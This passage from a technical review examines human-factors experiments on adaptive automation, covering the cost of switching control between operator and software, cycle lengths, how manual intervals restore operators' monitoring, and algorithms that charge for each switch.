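Rowan found no reliable difference in performance between the 30 seconds before a switch and the 30 seconds after it. People may have kept up their scores by trying harder. But Rowan used a composite score averaged over five-second intervals, so a short lapse in one task might not have changed it much.

People also rated their workload once a minute, starting 30 seconds into the run, so one rating fell half a minute before each switch and another half a minute after it. Rowan took these ratings as further evidence that switches raise workload. However, the reported comparison is between manual and automated tracking, not between ratings before and after a switch. Near the switches, ratings averaged 50.5% for manual tracking and 38.7% for automated tracking, compared with 50.5% and 37.0% over the whole run. If people felt busier half a minute after a switch, the difference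 must have been slight.

The heart data are too coarse to measure the dip because Rowan averaged them over each five-minute segment. They do show a small benefit of automation, since people's heart rates were about one beat per minute lower when the software did the tracking.

#### Switches that people missed

Fifteen of the 40 people did not immediately notice that tracking was automated, either at the start of the run or after a switch. They had learned about the two modes in training, and the system gave six visible or audible cues. In Rowan's second study, six people misread the mode before Rowan added extra instructions.

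Someone who misses a switch to automation keeps trying to track, so the automation gives them no relief. This mode error is fairly harmless because the software is tracking, but the same error when control returns to the person would leave nobody tracking. Missed switches could also explain some of the change in pupil size, since people who were unsure of the mode had to work out who was in control.

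The second study also shows that people need time to settle in even without a switch. Another 40 people did two 10-minute runs, one with manual tracking and one with automated tracking. They had lower scores and larger pupils in whichever run came first. Rowan attributed this to the time it takes to become familiar with a running system, but nerves or lack of practice could also explain it. A similar effect may have slowed the first decisions in the experiment by Ballas and colleagues.

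### Adding the switch to a workload model

Designers would like to estimate the cost of switching before they build a system. To do this, Rowan used the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which simulates an operator's work as a series of tasks. The modeller specifies when each task occurs and how much it draws on resources such as vision, hearing, thought and movement. IMPRINT adds up the demands at each moment and adds more when tasks compete for the same resource.

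The original model had no period of adjustment after a switch. Based on experts' ratings, manual tracking had a demand of 11.3, automated tracking 1.67, and fuel management 13.37. The operator's predicted workload dropped immediately when the software took over tracking, and returned immediately to the manual level when the software handed it back.

After seeing the pupil data, Rowan added a 30-second transition task at 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Its demand was 7.6, slightly less than watching the gauges. Rowan took this value from IMPRINT's standard rating scales because the experts had never experienced switches like these. The new task raised the average predicted workload for all four groups, which each had the conditions in a different order.

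| Group | Without transition task | With transition task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.72 | 31.00 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 29.03 | 30.63 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 29.02 | 30.81 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 28.71 | 29.78 | 1.07 |

These increases are larger than the new task alone could produce. Three 30-second transitions take up 90 of the 1,200 seconds in a run, so a demand of 7.6 should add 7.6 × 90 / 1,200, or about 0.6, to the average. Competition between the transition and other tasks may account for some of the remaining increase.

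Chance may also explain some of the changes in predicted workload. Of the 16 predictions for individual five-minute segments, two fell slightly, by 0.17 and 0.19, although an extra task should never reduce workload. If the simulated timing of events varied between runs of the model, that could explain the decreases, and it could have inflated some of the increases too. The largest increase, from 23.79 to 28.15 for one group under high load with automated tracking, is more than five times what the transition task would add directly to a five-minute segment.

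Rowan built the 30-second duration into the revised model, so the model is not independent evidence that a switch requires 30 seconds of extra effort. A test would need new participants and a different schedule of switches. The model still shows how sharply workload can peak while its average barely changes. Under low load with automated tracking, the original workload predictions averaged about 13.5, so the transition task would raise workload by more than half for 30 seconds.

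If each switch did cause 30 seconds of extra effort, an operator who switched every five minutes would be making that extra effort 10% of the time, and one who switched every minute would be making it half the time. Rowan's participants never switched that often, though, and people who do may learn to recover faster.

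## Experiments with cycles of a minute or less

An automated system that responds to workload could switch control back and forth every few seconds. It takes over tracking when the pilot is overloaded and hands it back when the workload falls. If the effort of resuming overloads the pilot again, the cycle repeats. Scallen and colleagues wanted to know how pilots would cope with switching this fast. On their quickest schedule, control changed hands every 15 seconds, 20 times as often as in Rowan's runs.

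Their six pilots averaged 3,708 flying hours. Three flew mainly small planes, two were military aviators and one flew airliners. Each pilot did nine five-minute trials, one for every combination of three interval lengths (15, 30 or 60 seconds) and three levels of tracking difficulty. A sum of seven sine waves moved the crosshair, and the researchers changed the size and speed of the waves to vary the difficulty. So that pilots would monitor the automation, the researchers made it fail 10% of the time, handing tracking back soon after taking it over.

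### Better tracking, more effort

The researchers expected short intervals to disrupt tracking. Instead, pilots tracked most accurately with 15-second intervals, and error rose as the intervals got longer.

| Measure | Effect of interval length | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, all manual tracking | Lowest at 15 seconds | Below 0.05 |
| Tracking error, first 15 seconds after a handback | No reliable difference | Above 0.4 |
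| Rated time load | Highest at 15 seconds | 0.06 |
| Rated mental effort | Highest at 15 seconds | 0.08 |
| Rated stress | No reliable difference | Not given |
| Fuel error and response to gauges and lights | No reliable difference | Not given |

Tracking error differed reliably only between the 15- and 60-second schedules. Scallen and colleagues concluded that pilots tracked better on the fastest schedule because they worked harder. They describe the ratings of time load and effort as significantly higher on that schedule, although both p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

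The ratings are also hard to compare because pilots gave them 15 seconds before the end of each trial, regardless of how recently control had switched. If the trials ran exactly to schedule, the last switch came 45 seconds before the rating with 60-second intervals, 15 seconds before it with 30-second intervals, and at the same moment with 15-second intervals. Pilots may have reported more effort with 15-second intervals partly because they had to answer during a switch.

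The planned failures may also have added to the effort, because pilots on the fastest schedule had to deal with more unexpected handbacks. A trial with 15-second intervals had about ten automated intervals, and so about one failure. A trial with 60-second intervals had only two or three automated intervals, so a failure would occur in about one trial in four.

Five of the six pilots answered all the questions in a survey afterwards. Most agreed that automating the tracking had reduced their workload, but they found the changes of control moderately distracting. Three said they could not track at their best immediately after a handback. Two of those three said they recovered fairly quickly and the time they needed was moderately related to cycle length. However, the pilots said they could tell the three schedules apart only moderately well, so their comments are better evidence about switching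 in general than about 15-second intervals.

### The first 15 seconds after a handback

The first 15 seconds after a handback make up the whole manual interval when intervals last 15 seconds, but only a quarter of it when they last 60. When Scallen and colleagues compared only these 15 seconds, tracking error no longer depended on the schedule.

The higher error with 60-second intervals must therefore have come mostly from the last 45 seconds. For example, if error was 10% higher over the full minute than on the 15-second schedule, but the same for the first 15 seconds, it would have to be about 13% higher in the remaining 45. The researchers also concluded that pilots' tracking got progressively worse during a manual interval. Difficulty resuming control would instead produce the most error just after the handback. If pilots had such difficulty, it was too small or too brief to outweigh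 the later decline.

Handbacks may have hurt fuel management in a way that the averages for whole trials had hidden. In the first 15 seconds after a handback, pilots tended to manage fuel worse when the tracking was harder (p = 0.059). They may have briefly neglected the fuel to get the crosshair under control. The evidence is thin because the program calculated fuel error only every five seconds, giving three readings per handback. Scallen and colleagues suggested that a system could briefly automate the fuel task while the pilot readjusts to tracking. They also wrote that the length of the automated interval affected fuel management just after a handback, but their results show only an effect of tracking difficulty.

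### What the abstract gets wrong

The paper's abstract concludes that excessively short cycles disrupt performance when people do several tasks at once. The tracking data do not support this, since pilots tracked best on the shortest cycle and did not do reliably worse on anything else. In the body of the paper, the researchers call this result counter-intuitive. Pilots in a preliminary study had told them that very short cycles made it hard to regain manual control, and the researchers acknowledge that the new data do not support this. The ratings and comments suggest that rapid switching is tiring or distracting, which is a reason to be wary of it but not evidence that it worsens performance.

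*Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation* (Scallen, Duley and Hancock, 1994), an earlier account, has no such conclusion in its abstract. It also describes six pilots, nine five-minute trials and the same three interval lengths, and it reports that tracking got worse as cycles got longer. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence.

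The results also don't show that rapid switching improves tracking, because control alternated in all nine conditions and no pilot did a trial of uninterrupted manual control. Tracking was better on the 15-second schedule than on the 60-second one, but both could have been worse than no automation.

### More switches or shorter manual intervals

The manual and automated intervals were equally long, so shortening them from 60 to 15 seconds made switches four times as frequent and also limited pilots to 15 seconds of tracking at a time. Either change could explain the better tracking.

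Shorter manual intervals seem the more likely explanation, because error was similar at first and grew later. A pilot can ignore the fuel and the gauges for 15 seconds and catch up when the software takes over. This is harder to do for a minute, when an average of two gauges or lights would need attention. Pilots may also be able to concentrate harder on the crosshair for 15 seconds than they can for 60. The researchers tested for mental fatigue by slowing a flickering light until the pilot could see the flicker, and found no change. But they tested only before, between and after trials, so they could not have detected a lapse of concentration within a single minute.

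The schedules also differed in two smaller ways. On the 60-second schedule, pilots had a longer break from tracking during each automated interval. Because a five-minute trial contains an odd number of 60-second intervals, they also tracked by hand for either two or three minutes per trial, depending on whether they or the automation had control first, compared with two and a half minutes on the other schedules.

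### What six pilots can show

Every pilot did every condition, so differences in skill between pilots do not distort the comparison, and even six pilots can reveal a large and consistent effect. For instance, if interval length made no difference, the chance that all six would track better with the same interval, whether 15 or 60 seconds, would be 1 in 32.

Six people are far too few to show that two schedules are equally good. The comparison of the first 15 seconds is especially weak because the fastest schedule had ten handbacks per trial and the slowest had only two, for totals of 180 and 36 across all pilots and difficulty levels. A real difference in those first seconds could have gone undetected, which also makes it less certain that the extra error came later in the interval.

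Practice or tiredness may also have favoured some conditions slightly. Scallen and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the trials, but with six pilots, each condition could occupy at most six of the nine positions. The group included only one airline pilot, so the experiment cannot show whether fighter pilots cope better than airline pilots.

### The same schedules with students

Hadley, Prinzel, Freeman and Mikulka tested the 15-, 30- and 60-second schedules on nine graduate students. Their paper appeared in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, the proceedings edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). The students did the tracking task from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 10 minutes on each schedule. At the same time, they listened to one tone per second and counted the high ones, which made up a tenth of the tones.

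| Interval length | Tracking error overall | Error in the 5 seconds after a handback |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| 30 seconds | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | 14.0 | 17.8 |

The students also tracked best overall with 15-second intervals, but their tracking just after they took back control was worst on that schedule. Both results differed reliably from those on each of the other two schedules. Scallen and colleagues may have missed a similar dip because they averaged over 15 seconds instead of 5.

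Surprisingly, the dip was largest after the shortest time away. If fading memory were the main problem, students should have found it easier to resume after 15 seconds than after 60. Monk's finding that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent also suggests that the dip should have been smallest on the fastest schedule. Perhaps a longer automated interval gave the students time to rest and get ready, or perhaps on the fastest schedule they were still adjusting to the last switch when the next one came.

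The two columns of errors are also hard to reconcile. If error averaged 23.3 over five seconds of each 15-second manual interval and 10.9 over all manual tracking, it must have averaged 4.7 over the other ten seconds. The same calculation gives 12.5 for the rest of a 30-second interval and 13.6 for the rest of a 60-second one. It seems unlikely that students recovered so much on only one schedule. The overall scores may include time when the software was tracking, which would change these figures, but the paper does not specify. These problems make the size of the dip less certain than the order of the schedules.

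#### Ratings and brain activity

On the NASA Task Load Index, students rated the 60-second schedule as reliably less demanding than the other two. This agrees with the weaker trend among the pilots. (The published test has the degrees of freedom for 14 people instead of 9, probably a misprint, but the result would be significant with 9 as well.)

Hadley and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity. The strength of three standard frequency bands did not differ between schedules. They also measured the P300, a peak in the brain's electrical response about a third of a second after a rare event the person is looking out for, such as a high tone. The peak tends to shrink when another task takes up more of the person's attention. The response to high tones did not differ reliably between schedules when averaged over whole runs. Around the switches, however, the P300 was smaller and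 later with 15-second intervals than with longer ones. The researchers took this to mean that workload was highest during the switches.

The P300 could have appeared larger on the slower schedules even if the students' brains responded identically, because those schedules had fewer switches to average. A 10-minute run has 39 switches at 15-second intervals and 9 at 60-second intervals. If the researchers used the five seconds after each switch, they would have had about 20 high tones per student at 15-second intervals and four or five at 60-second intervals. An average of four or five responses is noisy, and noise tends to make the highest peak look higher. The test was also only just significant, with a p-value of about 0.048.

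Hadley and colleagues concluded that the extra workload of short cycles may outweigh the better tracking, and advised designers to avoid rapid cycling where a poor return to manual control would do harm. Their advice has more support than the claim in the pilot study's abstract, because they found worse performance just after control returned to the person. But their schedules, like the pilots', changed the frequency of switches and the length of the intervals together.

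### Few later experiments vary cycle length

Most later researchers have studied what should trigger a switch or how the operator should learn of it, rather than how often to switch. Scallen and Hancock tested adaptive automation in a simulation with tracking, monitoring and target identification. Pilots monitored better, even though the software never took over that task, and judged the passage of time more accurately. Their tracking could become more variable when the strategy divided a task between pilot and software. Scallen and Hancock favoured triggers that combine the operator's performance with mission events, but they did not compare cycle lengths.

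Hancock (2007), in *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System*, gave 32 experienced pilots four ways of starting the automation and varied the display and the type of warning. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, also compared ways of starting it. When the operator or the software decides when to switch, the number of switches is an outcome of the experiment and depends partly on the operator. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) found that operators who switched often under one arrangement tended to do so under another.

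Two other papers come closer to the question. In *Adaptive automation as a task switching and task congruence challenge*, Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues set out to measure the cost of switching automation on and off, and to find out whether the level of automation should match the demands of the task. In a weapon-release experiment, Hancock alternated four-minute manual trials with six-minute automated ones, but used the same schedule for everyone. He thought cycling could still be a good way to share work if designers could make the handovers completely smooth.

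### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would set the manual and automated intervals independently. Three lengths for each would give nine schedules. The table gives each schedule's switches per minute and share of time under manual control.

| Manual interval | 15 s automated | 30 s automated | 60 s automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 4.0 per minute, 50% | 2.7 per minute, 33% | 1.6 per minute, 20% |
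| 30 s | 2.7 per minute, 67% | 2.0 per minute, 50% | 1.3 per minute, 33% |
| 60 s | 1.6 per minute, 80% | 1.3 per minute, 67% | 1.0 per minute, 50% |

Scallen and colleagues used only the three schedules on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the manual share is 50%. Tracking error differed between them, so something besides manual share must affect it. Testing the other six schedules would help distinguish the remaining explanations.

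If long stretches of manual tracking cause the errors, error should increase from the top row to the bottom and stay about the same within each row. If the frequency of switches matters, 15 seconds manual with 60 automated should give the same error as 60 manual with 15 automated, because both have 1.6 switches a minute. If people need a certain amount of rest from tracking, error should depend mainly on the column. Several explanations could be true at once, but the experiment could still show which one predicts the scores best.

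Researchers should record error second by second after each handback. At any point in the first 15 seconds, people on all nine schedules have been tracking for equally long, so a difference between schedules must come from what happened before the handback or from what people expect next. Trials of uninterrupted manual tracking would show whether any schedule is better than leaving the operator in control. Researchers should collect workload ratings in the same mode and at the same delay after a switch on every schedule.

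Each schedule should also have the same number of handbacks. Twenty handbacks take 10 minutes with 15-second intervals and 40 minutes with 60-second intervals. Researchers could split the slower schedules into short runs on different days to keep tiredness equal. They would need at least nine participants, and preferably a multiple of nine, so that each schedule appears equally often at each position in the order.

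## How long a manual interval helps, and what cycle length that implies

The main reason to hand control back to people, despite the drawbacks of switching, is that a period of manual work can make them better at monitoring the automation afterwards. To choose a cycle length, a designer needs to know how much people improve and how soon the improvement fades.

### Catching what the software misses

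Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn tested this and reported the results in a 1993 paper in Morrison's collection. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants then had to catch.

People without flying experience caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves. When software monitored the gauges, they caught only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes and was worse when they had other manual tasks. Experienced pilots showed a smaller decline, from about 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves to 55% of those the software missed.

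The team then tried returning the gauges to manual control for 10 minutes. Eighteen non-pilots did three 30-minute sessions, divided into nine 10-minute blocks. One group had automation throughout. In another, everyone took over the gauges in block 5, the middle block of the second session. In the last group, people took over in block 5 only if they had been catching too few failures. All three groups caught about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes. After block 5, the rate rose to about 62% in the two groups with manual control. Pilots who took over the gauges in block 5 also caught reliably more failures afterwards than pilots who had automation throughout.

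It made little difference whether everyone took over or only those who were doing badly, probably because nearly everyone was doing badly. In another paper in Morrison's collection, Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman give the cut-off as 57% for what seems to be the same experiment or a very similar one. The average was 35%, so most people would have fallen below the cut-off and had the manual block anyway.

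*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) matches the 1993 experiment in its three sessions, its 10 minutes of manual control and its two ways of deciding who got that control. It is almost certainly the full account of that experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

It is less clear why the manual block helped. It may have revived people's attention. It also gave them practice, because they had to deal with every malfunction in those 10 minutes, whereas under automation they saw only the few that the software missed. Any change of activity might have helped as much. No group spent block 5 resting or doing something else, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The reason matters for scheduling because attention would need reviving repeatedly, while the benefit of practice should last longer, with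 each session adding less.

### How quickly the gain fades

Hilburn and colleagues followed people for longer, over twelve 10-minute blocks. In block 6, just after the manual interval, people who had taken over the gauges caught 60% of failures, compared with roughly 30% for those who had not. The gap narrowed over the remaining blocks. In a later experiment, which they had not finished analysing, the benefit seemed to last for several blocks.

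Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman summarise the Navy programme's long-cycle experiment, in which a 10-minute manual interval separated two 40-minute automated ones. After the manual interval, people again caught about as many failures as at the start, but their detection rate then fell about as fast as before. The improvement appeared whichever of the three tasks the software ran, though it seemed larger for tasks like fuel management, in which the operator has to interpret readings.

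That summary seems inconsistent with the averages of 35% and 62%. If the second 40 minutes had repeated the first, the two averages would have been the same. Either the summary describes different data or the manual interval did more than restore people to their starting level, which would fit the idea that they had learned from it.

Parasuraman's team also tested whether a second manual interval could sustain the benefit. Non-pilots had 40 minutes of automation, then 20, then another 40, and took over the gauges for 10 minutes between these periods. They caught reliably more failures after the first manual interval than before it. The researchers concluded that repeated manual intervals can sustain the benefit over long periods, and that a higher standard of monitoring will require more frequent ones. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of the second interval, because the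 comparison group had automation throughout and no group had only the first interval.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) offers an explanation for both the decline and the recovery. Complacency here means the drop in monitoring that often accompanies automation. The model is a network of simple units whose behaviour changes as experience strengthens or weakens the links between them. It reproduced the drop in monitoring, the effect of a more complex task, and the recovery after control returns to the operator for a time.

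The model also reproduced Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's finding that people missed more failures when the software's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it varied. This suggests that varying reliability, like manual intervals, can keep people watching, although few designers would make a system less predictable on purpose. The model shows that learning alone could produce all these results, but it was built to explain existing findings, so it is weaker evidence about untested schedules.

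### Two minutes of hand flying

All the manual intervals in these experiments lasted 10 minutes. Lyu, Li and Lee tested much shorter ones in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance* (2023). Their 26 participants each made two flights in a Cessna 172 simulator. On one flight, the autopilot flew until the engine stopped at 42 minutes. The other flight was the same except that participants took over at the 10-minute and 30-minute marks and flew by hand for two minutes each time. Half of them did the flight with manual intervals first. The researchers call the participants student pilots, but describe them only as students from three Hong Kong universities who practised on the simulator beforehand.

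After the engine stopped, participants had to keep the aircraft level until it landed.

| Measure after the engine stopped | Autopilot throughout | Two manual intervals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average roll angle | 9.21 | 6.37 | 0.036 |
| Average pitch angle | 6.86 | 5.79 | 0.199 |
| Variance of roll | 251.14 | 126.83 | 0.041 |
| Variance of pitch | 115.34 | 58.79 | 0.027 |

Participants did better on all four measures after flying by hand. Three of the differences were statistically reliable, but none would remain so after a strict correction for testing four measures at once. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the measures tested hand-flying skill and participants had just had four more minutes of hand flying.

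The eye-tracking results are more informative about monitoring. Lyu and colleagues counted glances during the cruise only while the autopilot was flying. On the flight with manual intervals, the 21 participants with usable recordings looked at the attitude indicator 139 times on average, compared with 61 on the other flight. Glances at the altimeter rose from 34 to 73, and participants looked out of the window less. Four minutes of manual control in 42 was therefore associated with about twice as many checks of those two instruments. Some of the increase may have come from anticipation, since people who have had to take over once have a reason to be ready for the next time. If so, a system could get part of the benefit just by making a handback possible at any moment.

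The engine stopped 10 minutes after the second manual interval ended, so any benefit lasted at least that long. None of these studies compared two minutes of manual control with five or ten. That comparison would be very useful, because a shorter manual interval is less of a burden.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation across a wider range of systems and also found a modest benefit of 0.30 standard deviations (95% range 0.05 to 0.55) for safety and the handling of failures. The studies used many different triggers and compared adaptive systems with either fixed automation or manual work, so this figure does not show how long a cycle should be. Only two studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

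### What the operator gives up during a manual interval

Spending time on one task leaves less time for others. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had participants control a changing simulation while also watching a separate set of gauges. Software helped with the simulation for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. Kaber and Endsley compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

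People watched the gauges better when the software did more of the main task. The share of time under automation also had the strongest influence on how much work the main task seemed to be. Performance on the main task and situation awareness depended mostly on the level of automation. People performed best with low-level automation and were most aware of the situation with intermediate levels, though this awareness did not improve their performance.

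*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* probably describes the same experiment, with 30 participants and shares from 0 to 100%. There too, the share had little effect on awareness or the main task.

More automation went with better monitoring in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but this is compatible with Parasuraman's results because the monitoring tasks were different. Kaber and Endsley's gauges were always the operator's own job, so watching them well shows that the operator had attention to spare. Parasuraman's participants had to check the software's work. A manual interval can improve that checking and still take attention away from everything else.

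Kaber and Endsley concluded that automation "cycle times" longer than those used by earlier researchers might be beneficial. By cycle time they meant the share of task time that was automated, so their result favours more automation. It does not show whether to divide that automation into a few long intervals or many short ones.

### An illustrative calculation

None of these studies works out the best interval between handbacks. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published source.

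Suppose that a manual interval restores the operator's monitoring, and that once automation resumes, the chance of catching a failure falls by up to Δ. It falls quickly at first and then more slowly, with a time constant τ, the time it takes to lose 63% of Δ. After t minutes of automation, the loss is:

loss = Δ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

With Δ = 0.30 and τ = 20 minutes, an operator who catches 60% of failures at first would catch 41% after 20 minutes and 34% after 40.

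Each cycle also has a cost C. This includes the re-entry cost of both switches and whatever goes wrong because the task was manual for a while. To put everything in the same unit, call it one detection-minute when the chance of catching a failure is 100 percentage points lower for one minute, or 10 points lower for ten minutes. If an automated interval lasts a minutes, the average loss for each of those minutes is:

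average loss = {C + Δ[a − τ(1 − e^(−a/τ))]} / a

When a is short, C falls on only a few minutes. When a is long, monitoring has time to decay. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, and with x = a/τ it simplifies to:

1 − e^(−x) − x·e^(−x) = C / (Δτ)

For small x, the left side is close to x²/2, so a ≈ √(2Cτ/Δ). The best interval then grows with the square root of the cost, so if the cost per cycle is four times as high, the cycle should be about twice as long.

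The left side stays below 1 however long the interval is, so the equation has no solution if C is at least Δτ. In that case, returning control never produces a net gain, because one manual interval can gain at most Δτ, even if automation then runs indefinitely. In the example, Δτ is 0.30 × 20, or 6 detection-minutes.

With C = 0.5 detection-minutes, the best automated interval is about 9.5 minutes (the square-root shortcut gives 8.2). Doubling C to 1 raises the best interval to about 14.6 minutes. The table shows how much an operator with C = 0.5 would lose at other intervals.

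| Automated interval | Average loss in chance of catching a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 51 points |
| 2 minutes | 26 points |
| 5 minutes | 13 points |
| 9.5 minutes | 11 points |
| 20 minutes | 14 points |
| 60 minutes | 21 points |
| Control never returns | 30 points |

Any interval from 5 to 20 minutes is nearly as good as the best value, so a designer doesn't need to find the best value exactly. Making the interval much too short is worse than making it much too long, because the loss from long intervals can never exceed 30 points, while below about 1.7 minutes the operator would do better if control never came back. The 15- to 60-second cycles that pilots tried would fall in that range if every cycle caused this much switching loss.

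### How good the inputs are

Only Δ comes from measurements. Its value of 0.30 is the gap between 60% and roughly 30% that Hilburn and colleagues found in the first block after the manual interval. Δ is probably smaller for experienced pilots, because their manual and automated monitoring differed by only 15 points. Halving Δ has the same effect on the equation as doubling C, so their best interval would be about 14.6 minutes with C still at 0.5.

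The 20-minute value of τ is an assumption. It is about how long the original decline took to show, but nobody fitted a curve to the fading of the gain, and the 1993 results might fit a much slower decay. If 62% was the average over all 40 minutes after the manual block, and people without that block stayed at 35%, the gain averaged 27 points, nearly as large as the 30 points in Hilburn's first 10 minutes. Together, the two figures would put τ at roughly 140 minutes and the best interval at about 23 minutes.

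C is also an assumption, and it matters more than τ. This table gives the best automated interval for Δ = 0.30.

| Cost of a cycle, C | τ = 10 min | τ = 20 min | τ = 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 detection-minutes | 7.3 min | 9.5 min | 12.8 min |
| 1 | 11.9 min | 14.6 min | 19.1 min |
| 2 | 22.9 min | 23.8 min | 29.2 min |
| 4 | Never return control | 45.8 min | 47.6 min |

A C of 0.5 would correspond to a 50-point drop in detection for 30 seconds after each of the two switches. That is about as long as the longest rise in effort that Rowan detected, but no one has measured how many failures people miss in that time. Hilburn and colleagues noticed that scores got worse as the number of switches rose, in sessions where tracking switched between manual and automated control 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. Their analysis was preliminary, and in half the sessions participants chose when to automate,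 so people who were struggling may have switched more.

That value of C also omits any harm from the manual interval itself, which can easily be larger. Suppose there is one malfunction a minute and the software catches 90% of them. In 10 minutes of manual control, an operator who catches 75% misses 2.5 malfunctions. The software would have missed one in that time, and an inattentive operator would have caught that one 30% of the time, leaving an average of 0.7 misses. The manual interval therefore adds 1.8 misses. Its later benefit is at most 6 detection-minutes, which, with one software failure every 10 minutes, prevents at most 0.6 misses, a third of the number added.

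Two minutes of manual control would result in only 0.36 more missed malfunctions, so it could be worthwhile, but only if two minutes restored monitoring as well as ten. Even then, C would be 3.6 detection-minutes before any re-entry cost, and the best automated interval would be about 40 minutes.

A designer could avoid most of this loss by leaving the software running in the background during the manual interval to point out anything the operator misses. That works for a monitoring task, because two observers miss less than one. It is harder for tracking, because only one of them can move the stick at a time. The case for frequent manual intervals is also stronger when the software is less reliable. With the same figures, and ignoring re-entry losses, a 10-minute manual interval can have a net benefit only if the software misses more than about 19% of malfunctions. For a two-minute interval,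 the threshold is about 7%.

### Algorithms that charge for each switch

The calculation assumes a fixed cycle. An algorithm can instead choose who should have control at every moment, taking into account the cost of switching. If the designer knows how the person and the machine behave in each situation, the algorithm can start at the end of the task and work backwards. At each step it compares the future cost of leaving control where it is with the cost of switching plus the future cost with the other party in control. If nobody knows how the person will behave, the algorithm has to learn this from experience, and will sometimes give control to the worse party while it learns.

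*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) develops a method of this kind for a person who supervises a robot and can override it. If the robot hasn't asked for help, the person's attempt to take over succeeds only with probability p. Since the attempt incurs the switching cost h whether or not it succeeds, an override is worth trying only if human control would save at least h/p. If p is 0.5, for example, the saving must be at least twice the switching cost.

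Asking for help adds a cost, a, for the robot, but the handover then always succeeds. Overriding without an agreement can have the lowest total cost only when p is at least h/(h + a). With the values that Banik and Hovakimyan used, h = 0.3 for the person and a = 0.2 for the robot, this threshold is 0.6. Below it, human control may still be worth having, but the robot should ask for it.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude, and averaged 1,000 runs.

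| Rule for who has control | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the robot | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the person | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| The person when error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Banik and Hovakimyan's method | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The cost under Banik and Hovakimyan's method was 6% lower than when the person stayed in control and 11% lower than when the robot did. (Their conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which do not match these results.) Handing over control whenever the error was large led to a higher cost than never switching. They attribute this partly to unnecessary switches, but that rule switched about half as often as their method, so the timing of the switches must have mattered more than their number.

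The "person" in these tests was a second control program, which corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. Each run lasted three simulated seconds, less time than many people need to take over a car. The simulated person also controlled the drone equally well however long the robot had been flying it. Under that assumption, a manual interval has no effect on later monitoring, so the algorithm has no reason to return control just to keep the operator alert. To account for alertness, the algorithm's description of the situation would need to include the time since the operator last did the task and a curve for how monitoring declines over that time, which would require measuring τ first.

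## Forced, announced and self-chosen handovers

The simulated person in Banik and Hovakimyan's study flew the drone equally well whoever had started the switch. Real people's performance probably does depend on who starts it. An operator who presses a button to change control knows that the change is coming, can pick a convenient moment and is sure afterwards who is in charge. When the system makes the change, the operator may have none of these advantages, but doesn't have to put effort into deciding. Experiments have found benefits to both ways of switching.

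### One schedule for two people

Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman compared the two arrangements in the fourth of their five experiments in Morrison's collection. Participants did the tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in four 20-minute sessions. They always managed the fuel and watched the gauges themselves, but software could take over the tracking. Participants decided when to hand it over in two sessions, and the computer decided in the other two, with a warning on the screen shortly before each change. The software tracked without failing for two minutes each time, and then the participant had to track by hand again.

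The researchers used a yoked design. They recorded when one participant chose to automate the tracking, then imposed the same sequence on another participant in a computer-controlled session. Both participants therefore had the same number of switches at the same times, and the sessions differed in who chose them. If the computer had used its own schedule, the number and timing of switches would have differed too.

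On a score that combined the tasks, participants did slightly worse with automation in both kinds of session, but the difference was smaller when they chose the handovers themselves. In the sessions where they chose, scores got worse on all three usable measures as the number of switches rose from 3 to 10.

Yoked partners get the same schedule as the people who chose it, but it may not suit them as well. Someone who chooses can wait until the fuel tanks are full, while the yoked partner may get the same switch in the middle of a fuel problem. The choosers may have done better because of good timing, because they knew what was coming, or because they felt in control. The on-screen warning gave their partners some notice, but apparently not enough to make up the difference. Both groups always got the tracking back after two minutes, so the experiment didn't test self-chosen handbacks.

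The link between frequent switching and poor performance is harder to interpret, because people who were struggling may have asked for automation more often. In the yoked sessions, the number of switches depended on another person's difficulties, so the participant's own struggles could not explain any such link. But Hilburn and colleagues do not report the trend for those sessions alone.

Another problem is that, because each automated interval lasted a fixed two minutes, the people who switched most also had the shortest manual intervals and the smallest manual share, as in the experiments with cycles of a minute or less. The count of 10 switches must include changes in both directions, because ten automated intervals would have filled the whole session. Someone with 10 switches had about 10 minutes of automation and tracked by hand for roughly two minutes at a time, while someone with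 three had at most four minutes of automation and tracked by hand for about eight minutes at a time. Having less tracking to do should have helped the frequent switchers with the fuel and the gauges, though, which makes the decline more striking if it is real.

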